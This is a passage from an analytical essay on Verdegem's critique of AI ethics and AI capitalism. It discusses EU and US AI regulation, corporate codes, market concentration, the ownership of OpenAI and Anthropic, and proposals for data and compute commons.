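On the emissions question, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to cheat in this way, and none of them would write the software. Students who did not mention the scandal were more willing to write it. The researchers did not control who knew about Volkswagen, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but a story about consequences may influence developers more than a list of values does.

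This evidence suggests that giving developers a code of ethics has little immediate effect. Seger's claim is about what a profession comes to take for granted over many years, so the evidence does not test it.

### From guidelines to law

Verdegem's claim that there is no route from principle to policy has aged badly in Europe. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Recital 27, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, repeats the seven aims of the 2019 guidelines:

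- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The recital is not binding, and it describes the seven aims as non-binding too. But the Act turns several of them into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The makers of such a system must check the quality of its data, explain the system to those who deploy it, make it robust and let a person oversee it. The Act leaves environmental well-being largely to voluntary codes.

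The timetable of the EU's AI Act gives some support to Verdegem's point about slowness. The Commission's first draft, published in April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them only after such models had become prominent. Companies then had time to prepare, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed extending that time.

| Rules | Start under the 2024 Act | Commission's 2025 proposal |
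|---|---|---|
| Bans, for example on social scoring | February 2025 | No change |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | No change |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 at the latest |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 at the latest |

In the United States, states have acted first. A 2023 resolution in California's legislature, available on LegiScan, recited the Asilomar principles, but the state's later law goes much further by imposing requirements on frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), from the news site The Paypers, compares the new state laws. California's, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's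 takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has a similar law that takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

These laws address ethics washing fairly well, because a company that breaks a published commitment may now face a penalty. They do less to protect critics inside companies. California protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but a dispute like the one over Gebru's paper, which dealt with matters such as bias and energy use, would probably not be covered today.

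### Who writes the rules

Binding law still leaves Verdegem's main question open, because somebody has to write the law. The seven aims in the AI Act came from an expert group that, as Brevini pointed out, had many industry members. The Act also leaves much of the technical detail to European standards bodies, where company experts do much of the drafting. A requirement that a system be "robust" means little until these experts decide how to measure robustness.

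Companies continue to write their own rules, and some are now much more specific than the programmes Verdegem criticised. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models in September 2026. THE Journal reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. An outsider could test whether a model does these things, which nobody could do with "AI for good". But the principle of human control does not settle which humans are in control. Microsoft also had not yet used the draft in training, and it can revise the code whenever it likes.

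The dispute over Dario Amodei's proposals shows how hard it is to separate public rules from private interests. Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block dangerous training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to restrain.

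Sacks and Verdegem would agree on little, but both distrust companies that offer to help write the rules. Their distrust is reasonable, though a law isn't bad just because a company supports it. Regulatory capture often works by imposing costs that only large firms can afford, and New York tried to avoid this by applying its law's main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Large companies could still influence the law's content, for example by persuading legislators to require only the tests they already run. Voters can at least remove legislators who agree to that, but they have no say over Microsoft's ethics code.

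## Who holds power over AI and who benefits

In his 2022 article, Verdegem explains how a handful of companies came to set the terms for everyone else. He calls the result AI capitalism, an economy in which a few firms profit from AI by controlling data, skilled staff and compute (the chips, data centres and cloud services needed to build and run AI). He proposes common ownership as an alternative, which is more specific than the call for democratisation in his 2021 introduction.

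### How a few firms come to dominate

The process begins with commodification. A message is useful to the two friends who exchange it, but a platform company that records it along with millions of others can use the data to target advertising or train a program. Verdegem also calls this extraction because he agrees with the technology scholar Jathan Sadowski that companies take the data without proper consent or fair payment.

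In 2021, Verdegem described a loop in which a company with more users collects more data, uses it to improve its services, and so attracts even more users. He thinks this loop operates in AI too, since more data allows a company to train better models.

A company also needs specialists, and the large firms acquired many of theirs by buying start-ups. Verdegem cites the research firm CB Insights, which counted 29 AI acquisitions by Apple since 2010, 15 by Google and 13 by Microsoft. Each purchase can also remove a future rival. Compute is even harder to get. Smaller firms and most universities can't afford their own, so they rent it from the large firms, which collect income from possible competitors and control what happens on the machines. A firm that dominates its market then restricts access to its data and makes it difficult for users to leave. Verdegem calls this enclosure, a term for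 fencing off common land.

The data loop describes search engines and social networks better than it describes chatbots. OpenAI trained its early language models mostly on text from the public web, which it could collect before it had many users. Compute was harder to get. If compute is the main barrier, a newcomer with enough money can still catch up with the largest companies. That seems less likely if those companies win because they already have the users.

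### What market values show

Verdegem's main evidence of concentration is a table of eight companies' stock market values at the end of April in selected years. These are some of his figures, in billions of dollars, with the change since 2015 added.

| Company | 2010 | 2015 | 2021 | 2021 value as a multiple of 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 168 | 387 | 1,577 | 4.1 |
| Apple | 238 | 750 | 2,194 | 2.9 |
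| Facebook (now Meta) | not listed | 230 | 922 | 4.0 |
| Amazon | 63 | 197 | 1,749 | 8.9 |
| Microsoft | 270 | 387 | 1,899 | 4.9 |
| Baidu | 22 | 77 | 73 | 0.9 |
| Alibaba | not listed | 212 | 626 | 3.0 |
| Tencent | 37 | 198 | 764 | 3.9 |

Baidu does not fit Verdegem's argument, since its record shows that having data, staff and compute evidently does not guarantee growth. It had China's leading search engine, a cloud business and a large AI research programme, yet its value had dropped to $33 billion in 2020 and was slightly lower in 2021 than in 2015. Verdegem does not discuss this.

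Verdegem also writes that the eight companies' value has grown "exponentially" since the start of the pandemic. All eight gained value between April 2020 and April 2021, but so did most other companies. Microsoft rose by about 44 percent in those twelve months, about the same as the S&P 500, an index of large American firms.

Market value is a poor measure of control over AI. It reflects what investors expect a company to earn from everything it does, not its share of the AI market or who makes its decisions. In 2021, for example, Apple earned most of its money from phones. Market value does indicate how easily a company can raise money and buy rivals, which matters for Verdegem's argument about compute. But the table omits Nvidia, the company that gained most. Verdegem mentions it only among hardware and software firms trying to establish themselves in AI. Nearly every AI developer came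 to want Nvidia's chips, and by 2025 it was the most valuable company in the world.

### The prediction in late 2026

The companies in Verdegem's table still largely dominate AI compute, which fits his claim that winners take all. By October 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, but no university and few governments could spend even a tenth as much.

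The strongest AI models available to the public come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but only Google's parent company is in Verdegem's 2021 list. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, wrote that OpenAI was raising money in November 2026 at a reported valuation of $1.25 trillion. That would have put it fifth in the list, ahead of Facebook. Anthropic hoped for a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it went public, although some of its investors thought this was unrealistic.

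OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on larger companies to get where they are. In February 2026, OpenAI announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). Microsoft owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in a single quarter (Microsoft, 2026). In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) sees these stakes as a hedge in case the investors' own AI fails. Siegler admits that none of the stakes gives control, but suspects that the investors stopped short of control only to avoid attention, which is a guess about their motives. An investor that also supplies computing power can have more influence than its votes would suggest.

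The large technology firms do not hold the votes at Anthropic. Fortune described the company's plans in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026). A trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held jointly by the seven co-founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote, so public shareholders will have almost no control. Verdegem expected a few people to make the important decisions, and at Anthropic they do, but their power comes from legal documents, which his theory of data and compute would not have predicted.

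China provides the best evidence against a winner-takes-all market. Its developers make the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and these are only months behind the best closed ones. Two of the leading developers are Alibaba, which is in Verdegem's table, and DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund. Users who dislike an American company's terms therefore have an alternative, which enclosure was supposed to prevent. However, the largest open models still need expensive hardware, which many users rent from the same cloud companies.

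Verdegem's account has proved more accurate for compute than for AI as a whole. A few large companies own most of the infrastructure, but they have not prevented newcomers from building the best models or others from giving away models that are nearly as good.

### Who owns OpenAI

Verdegem uses OpenAI as an example of enclosure. It began as a non-profit that promised to share its research, but he wrote that by 2022 corporate investors, including Microsoft, dominated it. Its ownership has changed a good deal since then.

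OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent of the company after a restructuring in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. New investors have since diluted those stakes. Amazon now has about 5 percent, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times. If the foundation bought none of the shares that OpenAI sold in early 2026, its stake would have fallen to about 22 percent.

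The foundation still formally controls the company, because it appoints the whole board and can replace directors at any time. But nearly all the foundation's directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board after the restructuring, so they mostly oversee themselves. Events in November 2023 also suggest that formal control has limits. The non-profit's board dismissed Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

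Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that the restructuring also removed the cap on investors' profits, and that everyone now holds ordinary shares. Under the cap, any profit above 100 times the value of an investor's original holding would have gone to the non-profit.

"Dominated" is too strong a word for Microsoft's position. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology until 2032 but gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud services. Microsoft also depends on OpenAI as a customer. Its accounts show that it booked $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 (Prior, 2026), and one estimate puts this at around 70% of its AI revenue (Corden, 2026). Verdegem was right that OpenAI would stop being open, since it keeps its leading models closed, but his explanation that outside investors took over is only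 partly correct.

### Three principles and a free chatbot

In the 2021 introduction, Verdegem sets out three principles for judging such arrangements, based on Erik Olin Wright's *How to Be an Anti-Capitalist in the 21st Century* (2019). They can be tested on a free chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, such as ChatGPT.

| AI should | Wright's values | What Verdegem asks for | How a free chatbot does |
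|---|---|---|---|
| be accessible to everyone | Equality and fairness | Broadly equal access to AI and its advantages, with attention to future generations and the environment | Well, for people with an internet connection, though paying customers get more |
| represent everyone | Democracy and freedom | A say for all groups in what companies build and offer | Badly |
| benefit everyone | Community and solidarity | AI that adds to everyone's well-being and serves human objectives | Well for some people and badly for others |

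A free chatbot may give a student in a poor district the patient tutoring that only rich families could once afford. But the student has no vote on what the company trains the model to refuse, whether the chatbot shows advertisements, or when the company withdraws a version that people rely on. Users can complain or switch to a competitor, and companies do respond, but customers of any business can do the same. Verdegem wants everyone affected to have a real say, including people who never use the product.

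Who benefits is harder to judge because one person can gain and lose from the same system. A freelance translator may use the chatbot to write to clients and then lose half of those clients to it, while the shareholders gain either way. OpenAI could reply that its largest charitable shareholder will spend its gains on the public. By the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation had only just received the shares, so the small sum is weak evidence of how much it will give. But even a generous foundation would choose its causes without consulting the people who lost work to AI.

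People can also benefit from AI without having access to it, as a patient does when a hospital uses AI to read a scan. They can have a say without access or benefits, for instance if a city consults residents about a fraud-detection system and then ignores their main objection. Verdegem does not say which principle should take priority when they conflict. He presumably thinks having a say matters most, since people who have one can demand access and benefits, but he would need evidence that they usually get them.

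Technology companies tend to mean access when they promise AI for everyone. In *Scaling AI for everyone*, OpenAI wrote that giving everyone access to its products required compute, distribution and capital. When the company filed to go public in June 2026, Altman argued that AI should be widely distributed rather than controlled by a few companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). His statement resembles Verdegem's own argument, but "distributed" might mean that everyone can use AI or that everyone has some power over it. A company can give everyone access while its board still makes all the decisions.

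### The commons as a remedy

Verdegem proposes the commons as an alternative. He draws on Elinor Ostrom, winner of the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, who showed that communities can manage shared resources without privatising them or handing them to the state. In the 2022 article, he applies this idea to each of the resources that make the large firms powerful.

Verdegem proposes that citizens contribute data to a shared pool that they can also use. A data trust could run the pool. This is an organisation that acts as an intermediary between the people who generate data and the companies or institutions that want it. For example, patients could let a trust manage their medical records, and the trust could give cancer researchers access but refuse an insurer. Barcelona and Amsterdam have tested parts of such a system in DECODE, a European project.

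Verdegem wants governments to invest in computers that universities, small companies and community groups can use. One British example is Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Researchers can apply for free time on it. It draws about 5 megawatts of electricity, while the largest private AI data centre in September 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2, had an estimated capacity of 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Electricity is only a rough guide to computing power, but a gap of about 190 times is large enough to show that researchers could not train a rival to the leading general models on Isambard-AI. They can still use it to study and adapt models, and they could train useful specialised ones.

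Verdegem wants more public money for universities and public IT services so that they can keep staff whom companies would otherwise hire away. He doesn't estimate the cost, which would be considerable if universities had to match the company salaries he calls enormous.

Verdegem considers breaking up the large firms but thinks this could be counterproductive, because a social network is useful when it connects everyone. He prefers to put the technology into "public and collective ownership", inspired by cooperatives in which workers, users and other groups share control. Shared control would also guard against a state monopoly, which he does not want.

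Verdegem's objection to break-ups works for Facebook but not for much of the AI industry. Separating Amazon's cloud business from its retail business, or making Microsoft sell its shares in OpenAI, would not cut users off from their friends. Such measures could weaken the combination of compute and ownership that worries Verdegem, and governments already have laws for the purpose. By contrast, he does not say whether the public should achieve common ownership by buying existing companies, taking them over or building its own. Buying OpenAI at its reported valuation would cost a government about $1.25 trillion, and the government would also take on the company's commitments for chips and data centres, which Deutscher puts at more than $665 billion.

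### Can anyone take over AI built for profit?

In a chapter of the 2021 book, James Steinhoff doubts that a democratic public could simply take over the AI that companies have built. Many Marxists assume that workers can seize a capitalist technology and put it to better use. Steinhoff separates two questions that this assumption treats as one: whether the technology would be useful to a different kind of society, and whether anyone could actually convert it. He argues that earlier writers imagined AI planning an economy or freeing people from work, but paid much less attention to how it would be converted.

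Steinhoff sees several obstacles to taking control of AI. A factory is in one place, but AI depends on data centres, power stations, cloud software and poorly paid data labellers all over the world, so a group that took over one part would still need the rest. AI systems are also harder to inspect than a factory, whose workers can see how it runs, and this is a serious defect in anything meant to support democratic decisions. And they learn from behaviour in the society that exists now, so they would make errors if that society changed its basic rules. Steinhoff compares this to a government replacing all red stop signs overnight with purple triangles, which a model trained on the red signs would not recognise.

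Some of this has become less convincing. A current general model can often handle the purple triangles if someone tells it about them. Open-weight models also make partial takeovers easier, because a city or a cooperative can run one on its own machines without seizing a data centre. But neither development would help a city or cooperative train the next model, which would still require the infrastructure Steinhoff describes. He and Verdegem both find promise in data commons, but Steinhoff treats them as a beginning and expects real change to require transforming the energy and technology industries.

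### Should AI be democratic at all?

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the usual version of democratising AI, in which more people take part in more decisions about the technology, from design to deployment. He argues that it meets no real need for democratic legitimacy and duplicates existing institutions, such as legislatures and regulators. Participation also takes time and money, so it can create new injustices by favouring people who have plenty of both. Participants may overlook moral problems that seem remote to them. Himmelreich also does not think that participation is the right response to injustice. A majority can, after all, vote for a system that harms a minority. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the public bodies that carry out collective decisions.

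This is a persuasive argument against consulting everyone on every decision. It applies to Verdegem because his second principle requires that everyone be involved as well as represented, but he does not say in which decisions. An AI cooperative whose members vote on each new model would be very different from one whose members only elect the managers every few years.

Himmelreich's point about existing institutions is less convincing where companies make the important choices before any regulator sees them. The recent laws on frontier developers require safety plans and incident reports but let the companies decide what AI is for. Verdegem's emphasis on ownership addresses that. It also raises a problem that neither he nor Himmelreich solves, which is that users in Kenya would have no more say over a chatbot owned by the British public than they have now.

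### Whether firms would absorb the commons

Companies have profited from shared resources before. Programmers created open-source software for anyone to use and change, and Google built its Android phone system on it. Steinhoff describes how Google made Android the world's most popular mobile system while keeping control through restrictive agreements and closed versions of some programs. In 2015 Google also released TensorFlow, its software for building AI, for free. Outside developers learned to use TensorFlow, which gave Google potential recruits, and the software ran especially well on chips Google had designed.

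If anyone can use a data commons, the companies with the most compute will get the most out of it, and the citizens who supplied the data may end up paying for the products. Verdegem's own evidence supports this concern. To show that public investment encourages innovation, he notes that governments funded the research behind GPS, touch screens and Google's search algorithm. Private companies then made most of the money from this publicly funded research.

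Data trusts offer a partial answer because they can limit the purposes for which a company uses the data, or make it share the benefits. But such limits are hard to reconcile with the definition of a data commons that Verdegem adopts, under which data should carry few or no intellectual property restrictions. Opening the commons makes it easier for Google to use, while restricting it makes it harder for a student or a small charity to use. A trust could charge large companies and let everyone else in free, much as some software licences do, but Verdegem does not discuss such rules. He also leaves open whether the commons should eventually replace capitalism or exist alongside it. A trust's managers would need to know which before deciding whether to do business with Google at all.
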